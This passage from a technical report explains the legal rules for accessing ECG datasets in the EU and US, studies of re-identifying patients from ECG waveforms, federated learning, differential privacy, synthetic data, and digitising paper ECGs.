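In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a similar idea to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation without means reasonably likely to be used to identify the person, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Proposes Revisions to GDPR and Other Digital Rules*. Europe's main data protection bodies objected in February 2026 that the change went "far beyond" a targeted or technical amendment, as quoted in the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies urged to reject commission’s GDPR change* (2026).

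National governments also resisted it. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) reports that their October 2026 negotiating position keeps the existing definition and adds a provision on pseudonymisation. A September draft, described in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (Tar, 2026), also kept the general definition but would have stated that pseudonymised data are not personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the individual. When governments agreed their position, the European Parliament had not settled its own, and negotiations on a final text could not begin until it did. For now, developers should plan around the existing definition and the 2025 ruling.

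### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space is meant to give researchers a common way to apply for health data across the EU. The regulation that creates it, (EU) 2025/327, entered into force on 26 March 2025, but its effects arrive in stages:

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2027 | The regulation applies in general, though many of its main duties start later |
| 26 March 2029 | Access for research to most categories of data, including electronic health records |
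| 26 March 2031 | Access for research to further categories, including genetic and clinical trial data |

A developer will apply to a national health data access body instead of negotiating with each hospital. The permitted purposes include training and testing algorithms, among them AI systems for medical devices. If the body grants a permit, hospitals that hold the data must supply them, and the developer will work with the data in a secure environment. The data will be anonymous unless the developer shows that the work requires pseudonymised data. Patients can opt out, so these collections may have a selection problem similar to the one Kho and colleagues found with consent.

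The access body has three months to decide on a complete application and can extend this by another three. It can also charge fees. The system covers only electronic data, so an ECG that exists only on paper will be unavailable until someone scans it.

### Applying for MIMIC

MIMIC is a good example of credentialed access because so many researchers use it. Its clinical records supply diagnoses and outcomes for the Boston ECGs in MIMIC-IV-ECG. The steps in MIMIC's instructions are:

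1. Complete a training course in research on human subjects.
2. Apply to become a credentialed user on PhysioNet. Students and postdoctoral researchers must name their supervisor as a reference.
3. Wait for approval, which may take several business days, or longer if information is missing.
4. Sign the data use agreement for each dataset.
5. Use the data through a cloud service, which MIMIC recommends, or download them.

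Under PhysioNet's *Credentialed Health Data Use Agreement 1.5.0*, users promise not to try to identify any person or institution, to keep the data secure, and to use them only for lawful scientific research. Anyone who comes across information that might identify a patient must report it to PhysioNet. Users who publish openly must also contribute their code to an open repository, which helps others check the result. The promises still apply after the agreement ends.

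Users also promise not to share access, so every team member who handles the data needs their own credentials. The same clause makes it harder for researchers to use commercial language models, for instance to turn doctors' written reports into labels.

PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (September 2025) explains that the agreement forbids sending credentialed data to third parties through an online platform or an API (a connection that lets one program send data to another). It strongly recommends models that run on the researcher's own computers. If researchers use a cloud service anyway, the service must not keep the data, train on them or let people review them. PhysioNet warns that even a promise of "zero data retention" may be inadequate, because a service's logs and temporary copies can still hold the data.

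The notice is not entirely clear, because it repeats a ban on sending data through APIs and then gives advice on choosing one. The safest reading is that researchers need a service whose data handling they can verify, and should otherwise run a local model. They should also record the service and settings they used, because the terms can change without warning.

### The US Data Security Program

Since 2025, access to some American datasets has also depended on where a researcher lives or works. The US Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), the rule behind the Data Security Program, is meant to protect national security rather than medical confidentiality. The department argues that foreign governments could use large sets of personal data to blackmail people, spy and intimidate dissidents, and that AI makes such data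 easier to exploit.

The rule bans or restricts certain transactions that give "covered persons" access to bulk sensitive data about Americans. The six countries of concern are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. Whether an individual is covered depends mainly on residence and employer, not citizenship. For example, a Chinese citizen working in Boston is not normally covered, but a foreign employee of a Chinese company is, even when living in Europe.

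The Department of Justice's *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data* covers bulk data "regardless of whether the data is anonymized, pseudonymized, de-identified, or encrypted", so data that is outside HIPAA because a hospital has removed all 18 identifiers can still be subject to this rule. For personal health data, bulk means data on more than 10,000 US persons over 12 months. MIMIC-IV-ECG, with nearly 160,000 people, is far above this threshold, while the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database has only 47. PTB-XL's patients were recorded in Germany rather than the US.

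The dates are easy to confuse:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 28 February 2024 | The president signed Executive Order 14117, which called for the rule |
| 8 January 2025 | The government published the final rule |
| 8 April 2025 | The bans and restrictions took effect |
| 8 July 2025 | Full enforcement began |
| 6 October 2025 | Duties to run compliance programmes and carry out audits began |

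The University of California, San Francisco's guidance, *Department of Justice (DOJ) Executive Order 14117*, gives October 2026 as the start of enforcement in its overview, but its timeline gives October 2025 for the audit duties. The rule itself gives October 2025. The rule was still in force in July 2026, according to *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* in the official online code, eCFR.

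A week after full enforcement began, PhysioNet's *Access Restrictions Under DOJ Data Security Program* (2025) announced a block on certain controlled-access datasets for anyone who connects from an internet address in the six countries or has an affiliation there, and for other covered persons. PhysioNet describes the block as a legal obligation and not a judgment on the researchers' work.

It is less clear that the Justice Department's rule requires a free research archive to do this. The rule bans "data brokerage", which it defines as selling data, licensing access to them or similar commercial transactions. In one of its examples, a US researcher shares bulk biological data with a co-author in a country of concern while they write a paper together. This is not data brokerage because no money changes hands. In another example, a university in such a country pays for the research and receives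 the underlying data in return, which is data brokerage.

It is debatable whether the Justice Department's rule applies to PhysioNet. The archive charges nothing for its data, but its users sign an agreement that resembles a licence. The rule also exempts work under US government grants, although UCSF cautions that nobody has yet publicly interpreted the scope of the exemptions. PhysioNet's notice cites a separate US National Institutes of Health policy with similar restrictions, so the archive might have had to block these users even if the rule did not apply.

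Commercial developers have more to check. If a US company hires a firm in China to label ECGs from 20,000 Americans, the contract is a vendor agreement, which the rule allows only if the company meets set security requirements. The company must also run a compliance programme, commission an independent audit each year and keep records for at least ten years. If it sells the recordings to a firm in an unrestricted country, the contract must prohibit the buyer from passing them on to a covered person. A company unsure of its position can ask the Department of Justice for an advisory opinion, which the department tries to issue within 30 days of receiving all the information it needs.

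### Patient trust and the cost of delay

Strict rules protect the relationship between patients and hospitals, which medical research depends on. Patients let hospitals record intimate details because they expect staff to use them for care. Hallaj and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which most US adults felt relatively comfortable sharing data with healthcare providers, but they may be less comfortable sharing it with a software company. In 2017 the UK's Information Commissioner ruled that the Royal Free hospital trust in London had broken data protection law when it gave Google's DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test an app for kidney injury. The trust had not properly informed the patients, and the controversy did lasting damage to the project's reputation.

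Downloaded copies also cannot be recalled, and data without names can become revealing when combined with other data. The Department of Justice describes how journalists obtained 3.6 billion location points from a data broker and reconstructed the movements of tens of thousands of military and security officials. Location data reveal much more about where someone lives than an ECG does, so the example supports caution about large datasets in general more than it supports any particular limit on heart recordings.

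The argument against strict rules is that delay also harms patients, whose doctors may be relying on a model that nobody could test outside the hospital that built it. Restrictions can also make research less representative, because well-known universities get through the application process more easily than small clinics. Hallaj and colleagues think outsiders are unlikely to re-identify patients at present, but they expect AI to increase the risk.

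Some restrictions hinder research more than others. A ban on re-identifying patients and a duty to report stray identifiers leave honest researchers free to do almost everything they need. Excluding everyone in a country, or requiring consent from every patient in an old archive, prevents useful work and needs a stronger justification. The Data Security Program is hard to defend as a privacy measure because it treats de-identified and identifiable records alike, yet permits some unpaid sharing of highly sensitive data. Its defenders can reply that it was designed to stop a commercial trade in data that foreign governments could exploit, and that a government with other sources of information could restore names that had been removed.

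Official guidance gives waiting times for a single complete application, from several business days for MIMIC to as much as six months for a European permit. A developer who needs recordings from five hospitals outside a shared system may face five committees and five contracts, and the full study can't begin until the last approval arrives. It makes sense to apply for the external validation data at the start of a project rather than after the model is finished. A team that applies late may run out of time and have to publish with a model tested only on its own hospital's data.

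## Protecting patients: re-identification tests, federated learning and synthetic data

Removing names and dates from an ECG leaves its voltages unchanged, and the shape of a heartbeat differs from person to person. In tests, researchers could often use the shape alone to pick out one person's ECG among thousands if they already had another ECG from that person. In response, a hospital can alter the recordings, keep them on site and share only model updates, or release synthetic records.

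### Matching ECGs to people

The largest re-identification test on public data is in *ECG Biometrics with ArcFace-Inception* (Scagnetto, 2026). Scagnetto trained a network on 60,153 ECGs from 11,647 patients in Trieste, Italy. The network turns each 12-lead ECG into a list of 512 numbers. Training moves lists from the same patient closer together and lists from different patients further apart. Scagnetto then applied the network, without retraining it, to 63,895 patients in MIMIC-IV-ECG and 118,756 patients from Emory University Hospital in the Harvard-Emory database. Each patient had two to ten ECGs, taken at least 30 days apart.

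In each trial, the program took one ECG and ranked all the others in the same database by similarity. The trial succeeded if the top-ranked ECG belonged to the same patient. This happened in 82.9% of trials for MIMIC and 68.8% for Emory, where a random guess would succeed less than once in 50,000 tries. For new patients from Trieste, the rate was 95.1%, but Scagnetto had removed outliers from that collection and kept only ECGs from one model of machine.

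Researchers call the collection being searched the gallery. Success falls as the gallery grows, because more people in it have similar hearts, and rises with the number of ECGs on file for each person:

| Emory patients in the gallery | Two ECGs each | Three ECGs each | Seven ECGs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 75.2% | 85.7% | 92.2% |
| 2,000 | 70.6% | 81.6% | 90.1% |
| 7,000 | 65.5% | 78.0% | 87.7% |

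The re-identification success rate falls slowly as the gallery grows. It was 77.7% for a sample of 10,000 Emory patients with the same mix of repeat ECGs as the full set, and only nine points lower for the full gallery, which was almost 12 times as large.

Re-identification also becomes less reliable as the time between ECGs grows. Scagnetto ran trials with about 14,500 patients and only one matching ECG to find. When the two ECGs were a year apart, the re-identification rate was 78.5% for MIMIC and 68.6% for Emory. At five years it was 64.3% and 55.6%, so an old ECG was still enough to identify most patients.

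Wang, Khatibi and colleagues (2025), in *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing*, studied an attacker who doesn't know whether a person is in the public data. Their program had to name the right person or answer "unknown". They combined five public collections, which hold 106 people according to their table and 109 according to their abstract. They highlight an accuracy of 85%, but accuracy was 74% in the scenario they consider realistic. At the best threshold, the program wrongly matched 15.6% of unknown people to a known person and failed to recognise 12.8% of known people.

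Even 74% is probably an overestimate of the danger, because Wang and colleagues took the attacker's ECGs from the same public collections as the ECGs to be identified. The largest, the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, has only one recording of nearly everyone in it, so for those people both ECGs must have come from the same half-hour, with the electrodes in the same places. Scagnetto's results, from ECGs taken at least 30 days apart, are a better guide to what someone could do with an ECG obtained elsewhere.

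### What an attacker must already have

Neither study identified anyone by name. Hallaj and colleagues use the term "pseudo-reidentification" for cases where a program can tell that a recording is unique to one person but can't identify that person without a link to records held elsewhere. To identify someone, an attacker would need an ECG with that person's name on it, a copy of the de-identified database, and some reason to think that the person is in it.

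In Scagnetto's trials the right person was always in the gallery, whereas a real attacker must also recognise when the person is absent. With a threshold that accepts one in 10,000 pairs of ECGs from different people, the program accepted 70.8% of the true pairs in MIMIC. At that threshold, searching one ECG from each of the 63,895 patients for someone not in the gallery would still produce about six false matches. An attacker could choose to act only on the most confident matches. At 90% confidence, the program gave an answer for 58.9% of the MIMIC ECGs and was wrong in 1.7% of those cases, but this error rate also depends on everyone being in the gallery.

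Few people hold other people's named ECGs. Hospitals do, but they already know much of what a match would reveal about their own patients. A company that sells ECG watches could learn more, since a match could lead to years of a customer's diagnoses. These watches record only one lead, though, and Scagnetto's network used all 12, so its success rates don't apply to them.

Ordinary details can identify patients even without a waveform. *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* (Zhumagambetov, Giesa and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers used details such as ZIP codes, diagnoses and admission dates to match 81 news stories about people in hospital against Washington State's records, and found 35 of the patients. None of the studies described here reports a comparable attack that identified patients in a public ECG database. The practical risk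 is therefore greatest when a database links ECGs to detailed medical histories and reaches an organisation that holds its own ECGs with patients' names attached. The risk is much lower for a ten-second trace released with only a rhythm label.

### Altering the waveform

A hospital or device maker could try to remove personal features from a trace and keep the diagnostic ones. In *TIBECG*, Chen and Seita (2026) tried this for age and sex, but not for identity. They had in mind a home heart monitor that must send its waveform to a company's cloud service because the company won't put its diagnostic software on the device.

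Chen and Seita's network takes ten seconds of one lead, or 2,500 samples. It compresses the time axis to as few as 50 positions, adds random noise, and expands the result back to 2,500 samples. They trained the network until a fixed diagnostic classifier gave nearly the same scores for the altered trace as for the original, so features the classifier doesn't use can disappear. They used no age or sex labels in this training, but afterwards tested privacy by training other networks to guess age and sex from the altered traces.

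The test used 6,386 hospital ECGs in nine categories, eight abnormalities and normal rhythm. For each lead, Chen and Seita chose the setting that best hid both age and sex while keeping at least 95% of the diagnostic score. This score, macro-F1, combines precision and recall for each category and then averages the nine results equally. The median results across the 12 leads were:

| What the company receives | Diagnostic score | AUROC for guessing sex | Average error in guessing age |
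|---|---|---|---|
| Original trace | 0.674 | 0.792 | 11.1 years |
| Altered trace | 0.648 | 0.744 | 12.0 years |
| The classifier's nine scores only | 0.674 | 0.673 | 13.9 years |

The alteration gives about a third as much protection as sending only the scores would. On lead V4 it barely helps, lowering the AUROC for predicting sex from 0.847 to 0.835. Compressing every lead to 50 positions hides much more but keeps only 74% of the diagnostic score. Simple random noise does worse than the network. Noise that kept 95% of the score gave only about 7% of the possible protection.

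The small drop in the score, from 0.674 to 0.648, is an average over nine categories, so one diagnosis could in principle account for all of it, with its own score falling by 0.23. No cardiologist looked at the altered traces, and a trace can lose a small wave or show a change in an interval that a doctor would measure without its scores changing. Training a model for some other diagnosis on such traces without checking them first would be unwise. Chen and Seita also chose the settings using the same test results that they report, so the results are probably somewhat better than they would be on new patients.

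Nobody has shown that these altered traces would prevent a network like Scagnetto's from re-identifying patients. If the classifier can run on the device, Chen and Seita recommend sending only its scores, which does not reduce diagnostic accuracy.

### One round of federated learning

Federated learning leaves the recordings unaltered and keeps them in the hospitals. In the commonest method, federated averaging, a round of training goes as follows:

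1. A central server sends every hospital a copy of the current model.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own labelled recordings for a short time.
3. Each hospital sends back its new parameters, or the changes in them, and the number of recordings it used.
4. The server averages the parameters, giving more weight to hospitals with more recordings.
5. The server sends out the averaged model, and the next round begins.

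If hospital *k* has *n*ₖ of the *N* recordings and returns the value *w*ₖ for some parameter, the new value is:

*w* = Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × *w*ₖ

Suppose three hospitals have 8,000, 1,500 and 500 recordings and return the values 0.40, 0.20 and −0.10. Weighted by number of recordings, the new value is 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.05 × (−0.10) = 0.345. With equal weights it would be 0.167. The largest hospital therefore mostly determines the model, which is reasonable if its patients and labels resemble those of the other hospitals.

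The best evidence for federated learning on ECGs comes from Goto and colleagues' study of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an abnormal thickening of the heart muscle. It is one of 22 studies reviewed in *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026). Goto's team used ECGs and ultrasound scans from hospitals in the United States and Japan, and three sites took part in training. In external validation, the federated model had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96, compared with 0.79 to 0.82 for models trained at a single site.

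Studies of ordinary medical records show smaller and less consistent benefits. Li and colleagues report that across 16 Dutch hospitals, a federated model for predicting death after a heart-valve procedure had an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.65 for local models and 0.68 for a model trained on pooled data. In two Korean emergency departments, the federated model did slightly worse than the local one (0.896 against 0.910). *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) used data from 21 Brazilian hospitals and found large gains mainly in those with fewer than 500 patients. A hospital with plenty of labelled recordings may therefore gain little by joining, although its participation would benefit small hospitals.

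Most published federated learning systems are simulations, in which researchers divide existing data among imaginary hospitals on one computer. Regi, Srinivasan and Pandi (2026), in *Adaptive feature fusion based semi-supervised federated learning system for ECG arrhythmia detection*, report 96.8% accuracy after dividing the MIT-BIH database this way, and describe the system as preliminary. The simulated hospitals all share the same data source and labelling method, so the result is weak evidence about collaboration between real hospitals. *Federated learning in cancer imaging* counts only 6 real distributed systems among 68 studies.

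Real networks also have problems that simulations miss. In *Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation* (2026), two institutions trained a model to outline children's organs on scans. Firewalls blocked a direct connection, so the institutions exchanged the model through a cloud storage service.

### When hospitals label differently

Federated learning averages model parameters across sites, which doesn't resolve differences in how those sites label their recordings. *FedCVD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) brought together ECG collections from four sources in China, Germany and the United States. Because the collections used different labelling standards, the researchers had to align the labels and drop any recording whose labels didn't appear in at least two collections. Two of the four had no ECGs labelled with premature atrial beats,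 a common type of early heartbeat.

A missing label can mean that no patient had the condition or that nobody recorded it. If a hospital's doctors never record a type of abnormal beat, all its ECGs carry a 0 for that beat, even when it is clearly visible. Training at that hospital then penalises the model for detecting the beat, while training at another hospital rewards it, and the server averages the results. To prevent this, each hospital can exclude from the penalty any diagnosis it doesn't label systematically. Before training starts, someone therefore has to ask how each hospital made its labels.

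Zhang and colleagues found an even clearer conflict in ultrasound scans. One hospital had outlined three parts of the heart, while the other two had each outlined only one and marked the rest as background, so the same heart muscle was labelled as muscle at one hospital and as background at another. *One Round Is All You Need* (2026) reports that, in a simulation with medical images, plain averaging did no better than chance once labels for seven conditions were missing. A method for detecting bad labels also failed, apparently because it treated most hospitals as unreliable.

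Weighting sites by the size of their datasets can make a federated model less accurate at some of them. *Federated Learning for Epileptic Seizure Prediction Across Heterogeneous EEG Datasets* (Baykara, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) combined four public EEG datasets covering adults, children and newborns. With the usual weighting by size, the shared model was 89.0% accurate on one dataset but only 50.8% and 50.6% accurate on two others, which is close to chance. An average across sites would have hidden this difference, so a federated model needs to be tested separately at each hospital. Equal weights can help, as they did in a simulated study of heart scans that Li and colleagues review, but they also give a tiny hospital with poor labels as much influence as a large one with good labels.

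Poor labels are harder to find in federated learning because nobody can look at all the recordings together. *Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise* (2026) warns that a hospital's bad labels may go unnoticed until the shared model gets worse. As a precaution, every hospital can label the same small set of public recordings before training to reveal differences in labeling.

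### What model updates can leak

Keeping recordings on site doesn't guarantee that they stay private, because the updates depend on them. The simplest case is a model with one layer, which multiplies each voltage *x*ᵢ by a weight, adds a constant and converts the total into a probability *p*. With the cross-entropy penalty, training on a single recording changes the model in proportion to these quantities:

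- for the weight on voltage *x*ᵢ: (*p* − *y*) × *x*ᵢ
- for the constant: *p* − *y*

Anyone who receives the update can divide the first quantity by the second and recover *x*ᵢ exactly. Repeating this for every weight recovers the entire ECG.

Deep networks and larger batches make the calculation much harder, because the update mixes many recordings. Attackers can still start from random noise and adjust it until it produces a similar update, a technique called gradient inversion. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) found that such attacks had worked only on batches of up to 100 examples, and that a leading one relied on strong assumptions. In *Differentially private federated deep learning for multi-site medical image segmentation* (2021), the attack failed on more complex models unless the attacker also had the outlines drawn on the victim's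 scan.

Attacks have improved since. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes newer attacks that handle large batches or combine leaks from several training rounds. Most of this work concerns images and text, so the risk for ECGs is less certain, but a hospital shouldn't assume that a model update is anonymous.

Encryption can hide individual updates from the server. *Towards End-to-End Privacy-Preserving AI for Real-Time ECG Monitoring* (Yüksel, 2026) used a form of encryption that lets a server combine encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In a simulation with PTB-XL, accuracy was 97.8%, compared with 98.5% for ordinary central training. Encryption increased computation by 30% when each hospital had different patients, but by 1,200% in a more complicated arrangement. It also does not protect information that remains in the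 finished model.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect a result. Take two training sets that are identical except that one includes a particular patient. For every possible outcome of training, the method guarantees that:

P(outcome with the patient) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without the patient) + δ

The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller value is stronger. δ is a small allowance for the guarantee to fail. If δ is negligible and an attacker starts out 50% sure that a patient was in the training data, ε sets a ceiling on how sure the attacker can become:

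| ε | Largest change in probability (e^ε) | Attacker's maximum certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52% |
| 1.1 | 3 times | 75% |
| 4 | 55 times | 98% |
| 8 | about 3,000 times | 99.97% |

Zhumagambetov and colleagues cite Cynthia Dwork, who helped introduce differential privacy, as advising ε values between 0.01 and about 1.1. Clinical models often use higher values, which give weaker protection. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Autoencoder for ECG Anomaly Detection on Edge Devices* (2026) recommends ε = 4 after tests with ten simulated hospitals. The formal guarantee at ε = 4 is weak, although the table gives worst cases and real attacks may achieve far less.

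A differential privacy guarantee that covers single recordings gives weaker protection to a patient with several recordings. If ε = 0.4 for each recording, the guarantee for a patient with ten ECGs in the training set weakens to ε = 4.

Developers usually apply differential privacy during training by limiting the influence of each recording and adding random noise to every update. This makes rare conditions especially hard to learn. Suppose each recording can contribute at most 1 unit to an update and the noise is typically 10 units. A thousand recordings of a common rhythm can contribute up to 1,000 units, far more than the noise, but five recordings of a rare one can contribute only 5. Some noise averages out over many updates, but each update uses up part of the privacy allowance. The model can stop learning the rare diagnosis with little change in overall accuracy, so developers should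 report sensitivity for each condition with and without the added noise.

### Synthetic patients

Synthetic data come from a generator, a model that learns the patterns in real records and produces artificial ones. A generator can memorise its training data, so a hospital may not be able to publish the artificial records safely. Zhumagambetov and colleagues therefore tested four generators of intensive-care data. They trained the generators on up to 21,057 stays in MIMIC-IV, using nine measurements such as heart rate, blood pressure and blood sugar. The measurements were charted values, not raw waveforms, so the results may not apply to synthetic ECGs.

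The researchers ran membership inference attacks, in which an attacker already has someone's record and tries to find out whether the generator trained on it. Being in the training data can itself be sensitive, for instance if everyone in it has the same disease. In some attacks, the attacker looked for synthetic records unusually close to the person's real one. In others, the attacker also used other patients' real records to judge what counted as unusually close. The researchers mixed training records with an equal number of records the generator had not trained on, and used AUROC to measure how well each attack distinguished the two groups.

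When a generator had trained on more than 500 stays, no attack did better than chance. With fewer stays, some attacks succeeded, especially against a generator called Diffusion-TS, whose output was much closer to its training records than to other real ones. Records from eICU, a database covering many American hospitals, helped attackers just as much as other MIMIC records, which came from the same hospital as the training data.

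Zhumagambetov and colleagues conclude that such synthetic data can count as anonymous under conditions that a hospital can check, but their control experiment gives reason for more caution. They ran the attacks on the real training records instead of synthetic ones, which should have made the task easy. Two of the attacks still failed on sets of more than 250 stays, and a third dropped to chance level at 16,000. The failure of those attacks on synthetic data is therefore weak evidence of privacy. AUROC also averages over all patients, so it could stay near 0.5 while a few with very unusual records remain exposed.

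The 500-stay threshold has been shown only for four generators, one database and the attacks available in early 2026. The researchers expect attacks to improve and advise testing each generator before releasing its output. They expect that adding differential privacy to these generators would make the data less useful without much practical gain in privacy.

Even perfectly private synthetic records can't replace real ones in a final test. A generator's output is derived from its training data, so it adds no new evidence about how a disease looks. The status epilepticus model discussed earlier found 7 of 8 real cases, but eight cases are too few to estimate its sensitivity precisely. If a developer fitted a generator to those eight cases and produced 1,000 artificial ones, the calculated confidence interval might shrink to about two percentage points either side of the estimate. The real uncertainty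 would not change, because the data would still come from only eight patients.

Synthetic test cases tend to leave out what the generator failed to learn, such as rare forms of a disease, and they reproduce any errors in the original labels. A generator fitted to one hospital's records also cannot provide external validation, because it has no information about patients elsewhere.

Synthetic records are more useful earlier in a project. Developers can write and debug software on them while they wait for access to real data, and synthetic ECG images help train software that reads paper traces. The hospital can then run the finished model on real recordings inside its own secure environment and release only the results.

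## Recovering signals from paper, scans and PDF files

A hospital may have permission to share its ECGs but no voltage data, because it kept only a picture of each trace. Digitisation converts the picture back into a series of voltages, but only for the seconds of signal that the machine printed. Software now does this accurately for clean scans, and by 2026 the best programs also worked on phone photos and stained pages of the kinds included in their training data.

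### Why so many ECGs survive only as pictures

*ECG-Image-Database* (Reyna, Deepanshi and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that billions of ECGs exist in digital form and about as many on paper, on microfilm or as scanned images. Older machines could only print ECGs, and although newer ones measure the voltages digitally, many archives keep only the report. *Robust Transfer Learning for Paper ECG Recognition* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2026) notes that hospitals may then discard or overwrite the original waveform.

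Doctors are used to reading ECGs on paper and find it convenient, according to *Digitizing Paper ECGs at Scale* (Stenhede, Bjørnstad and Ranjbar, 2025). Partly for this reason, many hospitals print each ECG and scan the sheet into the patient's electronic record. The record then holds a picture of a signal that was originally digital.

Many ECG systems store recordings in a proprietary format that other companies' software can't read. Reyna and colleagues report that sharing the raw voltages is often difficult or costly, and that a printout or PDF is frequently the only way to move an ECG to another system. Asking the manufacturer for an export tool is still a worthwhile first step, because the original voltages are better than anything recovered from a picture.

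Leaving out paper archives makes a training set less varied as well as smaller. Reyna and colleagues point out that the populations least represented in commercial products are the most likely to have paper ECGs. The archives also go back decades and include rare conditions that a few years of digital records may lack. Many paper archives are decaying, and few hospitals have the money to preserve them.

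### What a PDF may contain

A PDF can contain an ECG in three forms that may look the same on screen:

| What the file contains | How to get the voltages | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Line coordinates (instructions for drawing the trace) | Read the coordinates and rescale them | Usually close to the original |
| A picture of the page | Digitise it like a scan | Depends on resolution and condition |
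| The raw recording, embedded in the file | Extract it | As good as the stored recording |

If a PDF stores an ECG trace as line coordinates, the signal can be recovered without image analysis. PDF coordinates are normally in points, with 72 points to the inch. Standard ECG paper runs at 25 mm per second and shows 1 millivolt (mV) as 10 mm. On a page drawn at full size, a second of signal is 70.9 points wide and a millivolt is 28.3 points high. If the trace rises 14.2 points above the baseline, the voltage there is 0.5 mV.

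Zooming in usually shows whether a file contains coordinates or a picture, since lines stay sharp and pictures break up into pixels. Developers should check this before they start, because converting a coordinate PDF into an image and then digitising it loses accuracy for no benefit. An embedded recording is harder to spot because the page looks ordinary. Reyna and colleagues have found such files "somewhat rare".

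### What a standard printout leaves out

A complete 10-second, 12-lead ECG contains 120 lead-seconds of signal (12 leads for 10 seconds each). The most common printout shows 2.5 seconds of each lead in three rows and four columns, with a strip along the bottom that shows one lead, usually lead II, for the full 10 seconds. Eleven leads at 2.5 seconds and one at 10 seconds make 37.5 lead-seconds, so 69% of the recording is missing. A layout with two columns of 5 seconds and the same strip keeps 65 lead-seconds, so 46% is missing.

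The strip shows every beat, so the loss often matters little for diagnosing the rhythm. It matters more when a doctor needs to see one beat from several angles. A premature beat in the sixth second appears in the strip and in the three leads of the third column, but not in the other leads. If a cardiologist labelled the full digital recording and the model receives only the printout, some labels will also describe details missing from the printout.

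In *ImputeECG*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect of the missing signal by blanking out the unprinted seconds of ECGs from PTB-XL, the German collection. A classifier's AUROC fell from 0.924 on complete recordings to 0.704 on the 2.5-second layout. When a second network filled the gaps from the visible parts, the AUROC rose to 0.923.

The network computed the filled-in seconds from the visible part of the recording and from patterns in other people's ECGs, so they contain no new information about the patient. Most of the fall therefore came from giving the classifier long blank stretches, and very little came from losing the information in the missing seconds. The loss was larger on a Chinese collection, where the AUROC was 0.948 after filling and 0.960 for complete recordings.

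Fang and colleagues also filled gaps in 43,633 digitised ECGs from a Chinese hospital cohort. This raised the AUROC for predicting sex from 0.826 to 0.858 and cut the average error in predicting age from 10.7 to 9.9 years. But these ECGs existed only as images, so nobody could compare the filled-in waveforms, which are only plausible guesses, with the true ones. Developers who fill gaps should record which samples are real, and measure intervals and wave heights only on those.

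Printing and scanning also limit the detail in the visible part. A scan at 200 dots per inch has 7.87 pixels per millimetre, which gives 197 points a second, compared with 500 in a typical digital ECG. Each pixel covers 12.7 microvolts vertically. A segment raised by 0.1 mV, a common threshold when doctors look for a heart attack, is about 8 pixels high, so a clean scan shows it easily. Scanning at 600 dots per inch gives 591 points a second and 4.2 microvolts per pixel, but the thickness of the printed line then limits accuracy more than the pixels do.

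### From pixels to millivolts

Most digitisation programs follow steps similar to those of the open-source system that Stenhede and colleagues built at Akershus University Hospital in Norway:

1. Segmentation: a neural network labels each pixel as trace, grid, text or background.
2. Straightening: the program corrects rotation and perspective, then crops the page so that time runs exactly left to right.
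3. Layout: it works out which lead each piece of trace belongs to.
4. Grid scale: it measures the spacing of the grid lines in pixels.
5. Conversion: it finds the height of the trace in each column of pixels and turns pixels into millivolts and seconds.

The segmentation network learned from 8,658 simulated images. Stenhede and colleagues tried several network designs and found that a varied training set mattered more than the choice of design.

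Older programs do the same work with fixed rules. The method in *VLM-in-the-Loop* (2026) finds the nearly horizontal grid lines and rotates the page by the median of their angles. It then divides 2.5 seconds by the width of a column to get the time per pixel, which is 5.1 milliseconds for a column 492 pixels wide. This works only if each column shows 2.5 seconds of signal. On a page with 5-second columns, the calculated heart rate would be twice the true one.

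In the conversion step, the printed line is usually several pixels thick, so the program has to choose a height within it. Qasmi and Ali, in *How Robust Are ECG Image Digitizers to Image Damage?*, describe a common solution, which averages the pixel rows and gives more weight to those the network considers more likely to be trace:

height = Σ (*r* × *p*ᵣ) / Σ *p*ᵣ

Here *r* is the row number and *p*ᵣ is the network's score for that pixel. If the scores are 0.9 for row 340 and 0.3 for row 341, the estimated height is row 340.25. If the baseline is at row 400, the trace is 59.75 pixels above it, which is 0.76 mV at 200 dots per inch. This averaging lets a program locate the line more precisely than one pixel.

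Misreading the layout or grid scale can do more harm than noise, because the resulting trace looks clean but gives the wrong measurements. Akershus prints its ECGs at 50 mm per second, twice the standard speed. A program that assumed 25 mm per second would turn a heart rate of 80 into 40 and double every interval. Anyone building an archive should therefore record each page's paper speed and voltage scale, which machines often print in the margin.

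Tall waves cause another problem when they overlap the row above or below. *PTB-XL-Image-17K* (2026) describes an earlier program whose output had a 97% correlation with the true signal on standard layouts but only 60% when leads overlapped. The Akershus system leaves a gap where it can't read the trace, which happened for 0.2% of samples in its own hospital's images. Leaving a gap is safer than guessing the missing values, as long as the next program doesn't treat the gap as zero volts.

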